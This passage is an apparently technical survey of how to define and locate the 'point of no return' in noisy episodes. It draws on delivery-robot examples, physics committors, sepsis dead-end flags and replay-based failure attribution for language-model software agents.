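The test also favours the new method because it measures harm against the same default used in training. The parking result does not depend only on this shared default, because the best agent there also had the fewest and least severe violations overall.

The hand-designed default determines which crashes count as unavoidable. Some trained agents stayed safe from positions where the default failed, especially in the parking task, so some of the crashes counted as unavoidable during training were preventable. Fewer preventable crashes would be counted this way if the default could also steer around obstacles, and more would be if it braked late.

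The method also relied on access to the noise. The simulator had generated the road friction and other disturbances, so the training program could reuse them exactly when it ran the default. On a real road, it would have to infer them from what happened, and several sets of disturbances could usually explain the same outcome. The comparison runs lasted only four or five steps, with a learned estimate for everything after that. They added 5% to the training time for the rover and 25% for the tractor-trailer, and longer runs or a slower simulator would add more.

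## The point of no return when harm is never certain

A vehicle moving too fast and too close to a wall will crash whatever its driver does next. An investigator wants to know when an episode reached such a state, because no later decision could have prevented the harm. In a noisy environment there may be no such moment before the harm itself, since even an agent in a very bad position can be lucky. The investigator then has to define the point of no return in terms of probability, which can be done in several ways.

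### Dead-ends

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) gives the strictest definition. A **dead-end** is a state from which harm follows with probability one, whatever the agent does, so h*(s) = 1. The harmful outcome itself does not count as a dead-end. The opposite is a **rescue state**, from which the agent can reach a good outcome with probability one. The agent can lose a rescue state through a bad action, whereas it can never escape a dead-end.

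An agent can enter a dead-end long before the harm occurs. Fatemi and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world called Life-Gate. An agent that steps into one region can keep moving for a random number of steps, but every path from there ends at a "death gate".

The delivery robot's world has no dead-ends, because h* is never above 0.6 before harm occurs. By the strict definition, a robot that skids and hits a cyclist never passes a point of no return before the collision. The world also has no rescue states before safe arrival, because even firm ground carries a risk of 0.01.

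This partly depends on how much the state includes. Suppose braking always fails to prevent harm when the ice reaches as far as the cyclist, which it does in six skids out of ten, and always works otherwise. An engineer with a map of the ice would classify those six skids as dead-ends. The robot cannot see the ice, so it treats every skid as the same state, with h* = 0.6. If nothing in a world happens by chance and the state describes it completely, h* is always 0 or 1, and every state is either a dead-end or one from which the agent can still avoid harm.

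### Three ways for an action to end in harm

Fatemi and colleagues also prove an identity for the danger of a single action. If the agent takes action a in state s and every later action is the safest available, the probability of harm is

E[h*(s′) | s,a] = P_D(s,a) + F_D(s,a) + M_D(s,a).

P_D is the chance that the next state is a dead-end, and F_D is the chance that harm occurs immediately. M_D is the chance that the next state is neither a dead-end nor harmful, but harm still follows despite the best later actions. In the proof, dead-ends and harmful states each contribute their full probability to the average, safe final states contribute nothing, and every other state contributes its probability multiplied by its own h*.

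The last row of the table is for a slightly different example, in which a fifth of the skids on the bridge carry the robot onto a slope where a collision is certain.

| Action | Enters a dead-end | Immediate harm | Harm despite the best later actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0 | 0 | 0.0218 | 0.0218 |
| Bridge | 0 | 0 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Brake in a skid | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Accelerate in a skid | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
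| Bridge with the slope | 0.02 | 0 | 0.057 | 0.077 |

In the original example, the third term accounts for all the danger of the bridge. A search for dead-ends would find nothing wrong with it, although the bridge is three times as dangerous as the detour.

The identity leads to a rule for limiting dangerous actions. Fatemi and colleagues want an agent to avoid an action in proportion to its chance of ending in a dead-end or immediate harm. If this chance is at least λ, the agent should choose the action with probability at most 1 − λ. The agent may not know P_D and F_D separately, but it is enough to obey

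π(a|s) ≤ 1 − E[h*(s′) | s,a].

M_D is never negative, so E[h*(s′) | s,a] is at least P_D + F_D, which is at least λ. The right-hand side is therefore at most 1 − λ.

This rule restricts the robot little when harm is rare, but the robot cannot follow it when harm is likely. The rule allows the robot to take the bridge on 93% of trips. In a skid, the robot can only brake or accelerate, and the rule allows braking at most 40% of the time and accelerating at most 10%, so the robot cannot obey both limits. An agent with many options can usually obey the rule (the hospital data that Fatemi and colleagues studied had 25 treatments), but the rule never compares an action with its alternatives. Excess risk makes that comparison, and it is zero for braking.

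Fatemi and colleagues prove that, in a finite world with fixed transition probabilities, some threshold separates dead-ends from all other states. The theorem does not give the threshold's value, which may be extremely close to 1. With estimated values, the analyst has to choose a lower threshold. In Life-Gate, where training was not quite complete, a threshold of 0.7 marked most states correctly. A state above such a threshold is probably a dead-end or nearly a dead-end, but escape may still be possible.

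### Thresholds instead of certainty

The simplest replacement for a dead-end is a state where h*(s) ≥ c, for some threshold c below 1. From such a state, the probability of harm is at least c even if the agent makes no further mistakes. The analyst can also use the agent's own policy π and look for states with h^π(s) ≥ c, where the probability of harm is at least c if the agent keeps following π.

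The two criteria can give very different values. For example, a robot on a quay might have a program fault that will make it drive into the water. Its own-policy harm probability is 1 from the moment it sets off, but h* stays near zero as long as someone could still switch it to another program. The own-policy criterion is useful for deciding whether to intervene, and h* for checking whether intervening could still help.

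Control engineers usually define the safe states first. The **viability kernel** is the largest set of states from which the right actions can keep a system within given limits forever. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that the usual computer methods, which divide the state space into a grid, can wrongly include unsafe states in the kernel.

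*Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum et al., 2026) defines a version for noisy systems. Its **probabilistic safe set** K_δ contains every state from which some policy avoids harm forever with probability at least δ. A state is outside this set when h*(s) > 1 − δ, so leaving the set is equivalent to meeting the first criterion. With δ = 1, the robot starts beyond the point of no return, because no policy can remove all risk. If we instead define that point as the state where harm becomes certain, the robot never reaches it.

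A **reach-avoid set** adds the requirement that the agent reach a target, with at least a given probability, before it enters any harmful state. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu et al., 2026) distinguishes the set for one particular policy from the largest set that any policy could achieve, which corresponds to the difference between h^π and h*. The added requirement matters when an agent can get stuck. A robot in a ditch may be perfectly safe, and so inside every safe set, but it is outside the reach-avoid set because it will never make its delivery.

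The last criterion measures how much the agent can still change. Let h^max(s) be the probability of harm if every later action is the most dangerous one available. The agent's **remaining influence** is then

u(s) = h^max(s) − h*(s).

A point of no return could be a state where u(s) is close to zero. In a dead-end, it is exactly zero. Since h^max cannot exceed 1, u(s) is never more than 1 − h*(s), so a high threshold for h* also limits the agent's remaining influence. The agent's later choices can change the risk by at most 0.05 when h* is 0.95, but by as much as 0.5 when h* is 0.5.

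### The half-way surface in physics

Physicists and chemists have a similar problem in systems without an agent. A molecule can keep one shape for a long time until random motion tips it into another, and they want to know when this change became likely. They use the **committor**, which *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (Lucente, Rolland and colleagues, 2021) defines as the probability that a system visits one set of states, B, before another, A. The direct way to estimate it is to start many simulations from the same state and count the fraction that reach B first.

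If A is safe arrival and B is harm, the committor is the own-policy harm probability. *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (2026) describes the committor as an undiscounted value function. The states with a committor of one half form a surface between the two sets. *Deep learning of committor and explainable artificial intelligence analysis* (2026) describes one half as the value expected at a molecule's transition state, where the molecule is equally likely to go either way. Using the one-half surface as the point of no return means setting c = 0.5 in h^π(s) ≥ c. When the habitual robot skids, its committor jumps past this threshold, from 0.049 at the start to 0.66.

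How sharply the surface separates the two outcomes depends on the noise. Finkel, Abbot and Weare (2020), in *Path properties of atmospheric transitions*, illustrate this with a particle in a landscape with two valleys and a ridge between them. The valleys are at x = −1 and x = 1, and the ridge is at x = 0. With noise of strength σ and height V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2, the chance of reaching the right-hand valley first is

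q(x) = ∫₋₁ˣ exp(2V(y)/σ²) dy / ∫₋₁¹ exp(2V(y)/σ²) dy.

On the ridge, q is always 0.5. At x = 0.5, halfway down the right-hand side, q is 0.99 when σ is 0.25, 0.89 when σ is 0.5, and 0.75 when the noise is so strong that the slope hardly matters. Crossing the ridge therefore almost settles the outcome when there is little noise, but the particle often returns when there is a lot.

In *Geometric early warning indicator from stochastic separatrix structure*, Shi, Serdukova and colleagues (2026) found the same blurring in a model of algal blooms under Arctic sea ice. Without noise, the model has a sharp boundary between states that lead to a bloom and states that do not. Noise replaces the boundary with a layer in which either outcome is possible, and for weak noise the layer's width grows in proportion to the noise. The point of no return in a noisy system is therefore more like a zone, and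 setting a threshold means choosing one line inside it.

### Trying the criteria on hard cases

The table applies the criteria to the robot, with its usual policy for h^π.

| Criterion | Start | Firm ground | Skid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead-end: h* = 1 | No | No | No |
| h* at least 0.5 | No | No | Yes |
| h^π at least 0.5 (half-way surface) | No | No | Yes |
| Outside the 95% safe set: h* above 0.05 | No | No | Yes |
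| Remaining influence at most 0.05 | No | Yes | No |

The skid passes three of the tests, but the robot's actions still matter after it begins. Braking instead of accelerating prevents 3,000 accidents per 10,000 skids, while taking the detour instead of the bridge prevents only 472 per 10,000 trips. Each decision to brake or accelerate therefore matters more than each choice of route, even though it comes after the supposed point of no return.

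On firm ground, the robot has no influence left, because the risk is 0.01 whatever it does, but it is almost certainly safe. Loss of influence is a sign of trouble only when the danger is also high. An investigator could therefore require both, for example h* of at least 0.9 and a remaining influence of at most 0.05. No state in the robot's world meets this standard, which seems right.

Slow erosion is harder to deal with because the point of no return depends on the chosen threshold. Suppose a robot carrying urgent medicine makes 20 unnecessary stops. The least achievable probability that the patient comes to harm starts at 0.05 and rises by 0.045 with each stop, until it reaches 0.95. The point of no return is the tenth stop with a threshold of 0.5 and the seventeenth with a threshold of 0.8, although all 20 stops have the same excess risk. For the skid, by contrast, any threshold above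 0.0218 and up to 0.6 gives the same point of no return.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these patterns in tasks that a software agent fails. It adds up all the falls in the agent's chance of success, then classifies the failure as a "cliff" if the largest fall makes up at least half of the total, and as "erosion" otherwise. By the same test, the medicine robot's rising risk would count as erosion, because its largest step is only about a twentieth of the total. For a failure like this, a list of the excess risk at each step is more informative than a single point.

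Some actions cannot be undone but are not dangerous. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar et al., 2022) calls a state irreversible if the agent cannot get back from it to where it started. In the paper's example, a robot arm pushes an object off a table and cannot reach it. A person has to put the object back, but nobody has come to harm. Handing over a parcel is just as irreversible, and it is the purpose of a delivery robot's trip. Conversely, a skid is dangerous even though the robot may be back on firm ground a moment later. Every dead-end is irreversible if the agent started somewhere safer, but most irreversible states are not dead-ends.

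Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so Xie and colleagues can find where irreversibility began by repeatedly halving a recorded episode. For an episode of 1,000 steps, this means asking a human about ten questions. The same search would work for dead-ends, but it can fail for a probability threshold c, because the risk can rise above c, fall below it and rise again.

In a lucky escape, a robot skids, brakes and crosses safely, so it has passed a threshold of 0.5 and returned. The calculation can still be right, because a robot that brakes should escape from 40% of skids, but "no return" is a poor name for a threshold this low.

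Some definitions rule out escapes. Shen and colleagues place the point of no return at the first step after which the upper confidence bound on the agent's chance of success stays at or below 0.15 for the rest of the run. A run that recovers has no such point. This definition suits the study of failed runs, but nobody can apply it during a run, because it depends on what happens later. A warning system has to use the first crossing and accept that some agents will escape.

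### What a threshold implies

The number of crossings and escapes has a simple limit when the measure is the agent's own-policy harm probability. As long as the agent follows π, h^π has no tendency to rise or fall from one step to the next. Its value at the start is also the overall probability of harm. If an episode reaches a state with h^π(s) ≥ c, the chance of harm from there is at least c, however the agent got there. Therefore

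h^π(start) ≥ P(crossing) × P(harm | crossing) ≥ P(crossing) × c,

and dividing by c gives

P(crossing) ≤ h^π(start)/c.

Among the episodes that cross, at most a share 1 − c escape harm.

Suppose an agent's harm probability is 0.02 at the start and the threshold is 0.5. At most 0.02/0.5 = 4% of its episodes ever cross the threshold, and at most half of those escape harm. In 10,000 episodes, about 200 end in harm, and all of these cross the threshold, if only at the moment of harm, when the probability becomes 1. The expected number of crossings is therefore between 200 and 400, with at most 200 escapes. The next table shows how these limits change with the threshold.

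| Threshold c | Most crossings in 10,000 episodes | Largest share that can escape | Most escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 90% | 1,800 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| 0.8 | 250 | 20% | 50 |
| 0.95 | 211 | 5% | 11 |

A low threshold gives more warning and more false alarms. A high threshold gives few false alarms, but the agent may not cross it until the harm happens.

The habitual robot stays well within the limits. Its harm probability at the start is 0.049, so at most 9.8% of its episodes can cross a threshold of 0.5. The actual share is 6.94%, because it skids in 6% of episodes and comes to harm on firm ground in another 0.94%. Of the episodes that cross, 29% end without harm. The accidents on firm ground make up 19% of all its harm, and they come without warning because the probability jumps straight from 0.01 to 1.

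The limit on crossings fails if we replace h^π with h*, because unsafe choices raise h* on average. At the start h* is 0.0218, which would allow at most 4.4% of episodes to cross 0.5. But a robot that always takes the bridge skids in 10% of episodes and comes to harm on firm ground in another 0.9%, so 10.9% of its episodes cross. The limit h*(start)/c holds only for an agent that always chooses the safest action. For any other agent, h^π(start)/c still limits how often h* crosses c, because h* is never higher than h^π.

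The limit on escapes, however, is stronger for h*. Once h* reaches c, harm has a probability of at least c under every policy, so at most 1 − c of the episodes escape even if a perfect agent takes over at that moment. For h^π, the limit holds only if the agent keeps following π. If an alarm prompts someone to intervene, many more episodes may escape, and these escapes would be a success for the alarm rather than evidence that it was wrong.

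All these limits assume that the probabilities are correct. Estimates from simulations also vary by chance. With 60 simulations from a state whose true value is 0.5, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.13. If an analyst checks a long episode at every step, some estimates may cross the threshold even if the true probability never does.

### Signs that come before harm

Investigators who study only accidents often find that the same event came before most of them. This doesn't establish that the event is the point of no return, because the probability of the event given harm can be very different from the probability of harm given the event.

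Finkel and colleagues explain the difference with sudden stratospheric warmings, which disrupt the winds that normally circle the pole in winter. These warmings happen about twice every three years and can bring extreme cold to the ground below. Earlier studies of weather records found that most major warmings followed "blocking", in which a large area of high pressure stays in place and obstructs the usual winds, but many blocking events did not lead to a warming. Blocking is therefore a **precursor**, meaning here an event that sometimes happens before a warming. A forecaster who sees blocking today needs the probability that a warming will follow, which the committor gives.

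Finkel and colleagues calculated the committor for a model of the polar winds with only three variables. In this model, the committor is the chance that the winds will switch to a disturbed regime in which warmings are more common. To check their calculation, they picked 50 states at random and ran 60 simulations from each. About 95% of the observed frequencies fell within the 95% range around the calculated values, as they should if the calculation is accurate.

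The robot's accidents show a similar contrast. In 10,000 episodes, the habitual robot takes the bridge 5,000 times and comes to harm 490 times, 375 of them on bridge trips.

| Sign | Share of harmful episodes that had the sign | Share of episodes with the sign that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|
| The robot set off | 100% | 4.9% |
| The robot took the bridge | 76.5% | 7.5% |
| The robot skidded | 81% | 66% |

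Judging by the accident reports alone, taking the bridge looks almost as ominous as skidding, but the reports leave out the 4,625 bridge trips that ended safely. An investigator needs the last column to place a point of no return, and filling it in requires either records of harmless episodes or new runs from the same state. Even then, a high figure in that column does not show that the sign caused the harm.

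### What moves the point

Under the own-policy criterion, the point of no return depends on the agent's policy, so it can move even when the road stays the same. With a threshold of 0.8, a skidding robot that always accelerates has passed it and one that always brakes has not, though both are in the same state and have the same h*.

Whether a state is a dead-end also depends on the time horizon. If a robot makes one delivery after another, each with the minimum risk of 0.0218, the chance of at least one accident passes 0.5 after 32 deliveries. Even the safest robot would therefore start a month of 32 deliveries beyond a threshold of 0.5. If the deliveries never stopped, an accident would eventually be certain and every state would be a dead-end, so the analyst has to specify the period. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) does this by evaluating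 whether a system can reach its target safely before a fixed time T. Lindner and Hellmann (2018), in *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions*, make the same adjustment for noisy physical systems, where the set of states counted as belonging to a stable condition depends on how long one watches.

An example from Omidi and colleagues shows how much the time horizon can change a comparison between agents. At each step, an agent can either wait, which is safe, or try to reach its goal. Nine tries in ten have no effect. The rest end the episode, and suppose a fifth of those endings are harmful. An agent that tries at every step has a 13% chance of harm within ten steps, while one that tries on average once every ten steps has a 1.9% chance. Without a time limit, both have a 20% chance, because trying less often delays the end of the episode but doesn't make it less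 likely to be harmful.

Discounting can introduce a time horizon that nobody chose. Pan and colleagues point out that a discounted estimate of the chance of success shrinks as the time needed to reach the goal grows. With a discount factor of 0.99, a goal that the agent is certain to reach in 100 steps gets a value of only 0.37. An analyst who read this value as a probability would conclude that the agent would probably fail.

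The point of no return also depends on which rescues count. Suppose a remote operator could prevent half of the collisions that would otherwise happen after the robot brakes. The least achievable harm probability in a skid would then fall from 0.6 to 0.3, and the skid would no longer exceed a threshold of 0.5. The same applies to dead-ends, since a patient whom no treatment in one hospital's records could help may still have a chance with a treatment that the hospital doesn't offer.

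*The point of no return for climate action* (Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, 2018) makes several of these choices explicit. It defines the point of no return as the latest year in which the world can start to act and still have a 67% chance of keeping warming below 2 degrees in 2100. If exceeding 2 degrees counts as harm, this is a threshold of 0.33 for the least achievable harm probability, with a horizon of 2100. In the paper's calculations, the point was 2035, or 2042 if the world could also remove large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air towards the end of the century. With a target of 1.5 degrees, it was 2026, even with this removal. The point also depended on how fast emissions fall and how much risk people will accept.

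### Who sets the threshold

Once we have fixed the states, the actions and what counts as harm, the environment determines which states are dead-ends, but the analyst chooses a risk threshold such as 0.5 or 0.33. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, object that the term "tipping point" encourages people to confuse policy targets with properties of the climate system. The term "point of no return" can cause the same kind of confusion. If we report that an agent passed this point at step 40, readers may assume that the environment changed then, when the risk had only reached the analyst's threshold.

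The definition of harm is also a choice. Finkel and colleagues call the size of their sets A and B "a subjective decision", and that decision affects the committor everywhere between the two sets. If the robot's owner counts near misses as harm, every probability of harm goes up and the robot reaches the threshold sooner.

If the risk rose gradually, an investigator who picks the threshold after an accident can move the point of no return a long way. In the urgent medicine case, a threshold between 0.5 and 0.8 could put it at any stop from the tenth to the seventeenth. If a different person was in charge at each stop, the choice of threshold would determine who had the last chance to prevent the harm. Investigators should therefore fix the threshold, the horizon, the available actions and the definition of harm before looking at the episode.

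It is better to base the threshold for intervening on how bad the intervention is relative to the harm it prevents than on a round number. Suppose that an operator can prevent any harm by cancelling a delivery before the robot reaches the road, and that a cancelled delivery is a twentieth as bad as an accident. Cancelling is then worthwhile whenever the own-policy harm probability is above 0.05. For the habitual robot, this rule stops trips over the bridge, where the probability is 0.075, and allows the detour, where it is 0.023. An operator who waited for the probability to reach 0.5 would do nothing until the robot was already skidding, when cancelling the delivery would no longer help.

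## Finding the point of no return in recorded episodes

To apply a threshold to a real episode, an investigator has to estimate the probability of harm at each step. The record shows only one continuation from each step. To learn what else could have followed, the investigator can look for other recorded episodes that passed through similar states. For a hospital stay, this is the only option. With a software agent, the investigator can also restore an intermediate state and run the agent again from there.

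### Estimating danger from hospital records

Fatemi and colleagues applied their theory of dead-ends to 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. They divided each stay into four-hour steps, each with 44 measurements and one of 25 treatments. The treatments combined five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

One neural network condensed each patient's history into 64 numbers, which served as the state. Two more networks then rated every treatment. The D-network received −1 for a death and 0 otherwise, so its negated output estimates the chance of death if doctors give this treatment now and the best ones afterwards. The R-network received 1 for a recovery and estimates the highest achievable chance of recovery. If every stay ends in death or recovery, the two chances should add up to 1, so the R-network can be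 used to check the D-network for errors.

Fatemi and colleagues gave a treatment a red flag if the D-network estimated the chance of death at 0.25 or more and the R-network estimated the chance of recovery at 0.75 or less. For a yellow flag, the limits were 0.15 and 0.85. They flagged states by applying the same limits to the median estimates across all 25 treatments, because the estimate for the treatment that looks best is often badly wrong. A patient in a flagged state might therefore still have had a safe option.

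The table shows results for 2,942 patients who were not in the networks' training data. Yellow excludes patients who already had a red flag.

| Flag | Hours before the record ends | State flagged, patients who died | Treatment flagged, patients who died | State flagged, survivors | Treatment flagged, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 48 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Red | 24 | 10.6% | 12.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
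| Red | 4 | 22.0% | 20.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Yellow | 48 | 9.7% | 10.3% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Yellow | 24 | 13.4% | 10.6% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Yellow | 4 | 17.6% | 16.1% | 1.5% | 1.7% |

False alarms were rare, but the flags missed most deaths. Even four hours before the end of the episode, about 60% of the patients who died were in unflagged states. The 2.7% at 48 hours is at most eight people, since only 282 of these patients died. Fatemi and colleagues chose the thresholds from histograms of the same patients' values, which probably makes the rates look somewhat better than they would for other patients.

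Fatemi and colleagues looked at 151 patients with at least 24 hours of records before their first red or yellow flag and 16 hours after it. Survivors and nonsurvivors had similar measurements until the flag, then diverged. However, 77 of the 151 survived, so the first flag was a warning rather than a point of no return. A lasting red flag was much more strongly associated with death. Among patients who died, 32.6% kept a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

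### Why records can mislead

Doctors choose treatments for reasons that may not be in the records. Suppose a drug has no effect, and half the patients look gravely ill to a doctor at the bedside, though their measurements are the same as everyone else's. Of the grave cases, 40% die and 80% get the drug. Of the others, 10% die and 20% get the drug. The death rate is then 34% with the drug and 16% without it, so a network trained on these records would wrongly rate the drug as dangerous. More records of the same kind would not remove this confounding.

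Data are also scarce. Choosing among 25 treatments at each of ten steps allows about 95 trillion sequences, and doctors never tried most of them. The networks have to extrapolate, and nobody can correct their mistakes by trying a treatment on past patients.

The recorded outcome is also a noisy measure of the quality of care. In the sepsis and ventilation tests in *medR* (2026), a treatment policy trained only on survival did worse than one trained on whether the patient's condition was stabilising.

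Fatemi and colleagues also counted a patient's last record as death even if staff had disconnected life support or the patient had asked to stop treatment. If doctors stop treating patients in a certain state because they expect them to die, the records will make that state look like a dead-end, even if some of those patients could have lived. The clinical notes that Fatemi and colleagues cite as confirmation include a discussion of moving a patient to "comfort measures only". This shows that the staff had little hope, but not that every treatment would have failed.

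Fatemi and colleagues did not test the method on data from another hospital or ask clinicians to review its advice. They warn that even a red flag is not an exact dead-end and that nobody should use a flag to deny a patient treatment.

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to give earlier warnings. Their networks predict a distribution of returns, and each flag depends on the average of the worst part, such as the worst tenth. They also penalise high estimates for treatments missing from the data. This version warned of danger 10 hours earlier on average and increased detection by 20%.

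It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the distributions. The true return has only two values, −1 for death and 0 for recovery. If the chance of death is h, the average over the worst share α of outcomes is −min(1, h/α). With α = 0.1, a threshold of 0.25 on this average would flag any patient whose chance of death is at least 0.025. If the networks were perfect, the new measure would therefore only lower the chance of death at which a patient is flagged, which gives earlier warnings and more false alarms. Any other gain must come from better estimates. The confounding also remains, since clinical decisions can depend on a patient's lifestyle or insurance, as Killian and colleagues mention.

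### Restarting a software agent

Shen and colleagues avoided confounding by rerunning the agent, though they studied ordinary task failures rather than harms. Their agent, a language model with access to a command line, had 100 steps to fix a reported bug in a real software project, and an automatic test determined whether it had succeeded. Let h_t be the record of the agent's first t steps. Their **prefix value**, V(h_t), is the agent's chance of success if it restarts from h_t with its remaining steps. If failure counts as harm, the own-policy harm probability is 1 − V(h_t).

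They measured this value in five stages:

1. **Restore.** A program repeated the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the agent's computing environment. It compared the outputs and changed files with the record and rejected the episode at the first mismatch. Otherwise it saved snapshots, at first every five steps and later every ten.
2. **Screen.** The agent continued eight times from each snapshot, with new random numbers each time.
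3. **Narrow down.** If the success rates at two neighbouring snapshots differed by at least 0.25, the program ran more continuations from a step halfway between them, and repeated this to close in on the drop.
4. **Confirm.** The program increased the number of continuations on each side of the largest drop to 32.
5. **Certify.** At the first snapshot without a success, it increased the number to 24. If the upper confidence bound on success was then below 0.15, it searched backwards for the earliest step that also passed.

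In practice, certification required 24 failures out of 24, which gives an upper bound of 0.10 on the probability of success. A single success would raise the bound to 0.19. An agent past the certified point might therefore still succeed about one time in ten.

Shen and colleagues ran the agent eight times on each of 150 tasks, and it succeeded in 68% of runs. They studied failures only on the 21 tasks where it had succeeded two to six times. This left out most failures, because 280 of the 380 failed runs came from tasks that the agent failed at least seven times out of eight. In those runs, the chance of success was so low at the start that no step could reduce it much.

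The final sample had 47 failed runs and 15,576 continuations, or about 331 per run. All 47 runs had a certified point of no return. Seventeen failures were cliffs, with one dominant drop, and 30 were erosion, with a more gradual decline.

The largest drop typically came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first change to the code. One agent was looking for a bug in the way a plotting library spaces its figures. At step 5, it read the right part of the code, and 9 of 32 continuations from that point succeeded. At step 6, it searched for a different part because it had formed a wrong idea about the cause, and none of the 32 continuations from there succeeded. The search itself was harmless, but the agent kept following the wrong idea.

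### Why one decisive step is hard to find

Even with hundreds of continuations, the method often could not identify the step with the largest drop. Shen and colleagues tested its precision by simulating new measurements from their fitted curves. The full procedure found the right step in 28% of simulations and came within three steps of it in 47%. When the true drop is 0.3 and there are 32 continuations on each side, the standard error of the difference is about 0.11. A gradual decline also has several small drops of similar size, so a little noise can change which one looks largest. Shen and colleagues consider the certified point more reliable than any single decisive step.

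Part of the decline occurs because continuations that start later have fewer steps left. About 31% of continuations used all their remaining steps. When Shen and colleagues rescreened ten runs and gave every continuation the full 100 steps, the largest drop moved later in four of them. A late drop can therefore mean that the agent was running out of steps, rather than making a bad decision.

The curves can still show when to give up and restart the task. Without restarts, a random run on the affected tasks had a 0.44 chance of success. Restarting as soon as this improved the chance of success by at least 0.10 over continuing raised the overall chance to 0.57. Waiting for the certified point of no return raised it to 0.53. These calculations assume that the rule never interrupts a run that would have succeeded. They also leave out the measurements, which used far more resources than the task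 itself. In a real test with 240 restarts, the agent succeeded 39% of the time. The predicted rate was 45%, and continuing would have succeeded 26% of the time.

### Where judges place the mistake

Most work on agent failures relies on a person or a language model to read the transcript and name the first mistake. Shen and colleagues gave the 47 failed runs to four language models, which named a step in 162 cases and found no mistake in 26. Only 7 of the 162 labels fell on the decisive step. Another 67 came before it, 45 came after it but no later than the certified point, and 43 came after that point. Shen and colleagues directly tested 95 of the labelled steps, and at 64 of them the agent's chance of success did not fall. A human engineer labelled 30 of the runs and did little better, with 2 of 23 labels on the decisive step.

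This does not show that the actions at the labelled steps were good. The prefix value compares an agent with its own average, so it hides habitual mistakes. The judges were instead looking for actions that were wrong given the evidence. They were not reliable at this either, since the two newest judges each reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one where a single correction would have reversed the failure. Their judge estimates this from the transcript without running the corrected version. They object that replay can give unstable answers in multi-agent systems, because changing one step also changes later prompts and tool results. This is a good reason to distrust a single replay, but running many replays can show how much the outcome varies.

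Transcript analysis supports the finding that failures start early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model read 95 failed runs in full and trace each failure to its origin. The median origin was 18% of the way through the run. In 37 of the 88 runs with a human label, the origin came before the step that people had marked as decisive. The model judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the origin would have been enough to avoid the failure in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

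Wang and colleagues also found failures whose immediate cause was outside the agents. In 26 of 58 runs in one part of a widely used data set, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The data set's human annotators nevertheless named a responsible agent and a decisive mistake for every run.

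Some labels are easy to match without reading the episode. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied simulated airline and shop assistants. A rule that always named the last step matched between 67% and 96% of the labels, because most of these agents failed by giving up while the task was still possible. No action had made success impossible, so the label went by convention to the point where the agent gave up.

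Naagarajan and Streif also looked for the first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer complete the task. This is close to the strict definition of a dead-end because it depends on what any agent could still achieve. Only 66 of 596 failures had such a step, and on those failures the last-step rule did little better than chance. Shen and colleagues' agents all passed a certified point because that test was based on what the same agent would probably do next. An investigator who reports a point of no return therefore needs to say whether a better agent could still have succeeded.

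### Separating the decision from the reply

Each step of an agent's run contains an action and the environment's response, so when the response is random, a drop in the prefix value combines the effects of the decision and of chance. Shen and colleagues note that the drop equals the negative of the action's advantage only if the environment is deterministic. Their environment was nearly deterministic because the agent worked without a network connection and they rejected any run they could not reproduce.

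To separate the two effects, an investigator also needs to restart the agent after its action but before the reply. Let W(h_{t−1}, a_t) be the chance of success when the agent repeats the recorded action a_t and the environment produces a new reply. Then

V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t) = [V(h_{t−1}) − W(h_{t−1}, a_t)] + [W(h_{t−1}, a_t) − V(h_t)].

The first bracket is the loss due to the decision, and the second is the loss due to chance.

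Suppose an agent has a 0.60 chance of success before it calls an unreliable search service. The service times out, and the chance falls to 0.30. When the episode is restarted from just before the call, with the same call repeated and the service free to respond differently, the agent succeeds 58% of the time. The decision to use this service therefore lowered the chance of success by 0.02, and the time-out lowered it by another 0.28. An investigator who knew only the chances before and after the step might blame the agent for the whole 0.30 drop.

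The effect of the decision is much harder to measure here. About 23 continuations on each side would put the 0.28 difference two standard errors from zero, but the 0.02 difference would need about 4,800. The environment must also be able to produce a new reply under the same conditions. A simulator can do this, but a real service may have changed since the original call. To find the excess risk, the investigator would also need continuations by the safest policy, which is usually unknown.

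*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) provides software with most of the necessary operations. The software can make an agent choose again at one step, force a particular action, replace the environment's response, edit the history or switch to another model. Its basic test keeps the recorded actions before a step, lets the agent choose again at that step and runs the episode forward many times.

Choosing again at one step also changes everything after it, so this test can make an irrelevant early step look important. Suppose only step 2 matters, and the agent gets it wrong 70% of the time. In a failed run, starting again from either step 1 or step 2 lowers the failure rate from 100% to 70%, while starting again from step 3 leaves it at 100%. Shah's **point-of-commitment rule** therefore selects the latest step where choosing again still has a clear effect, which is step 2.

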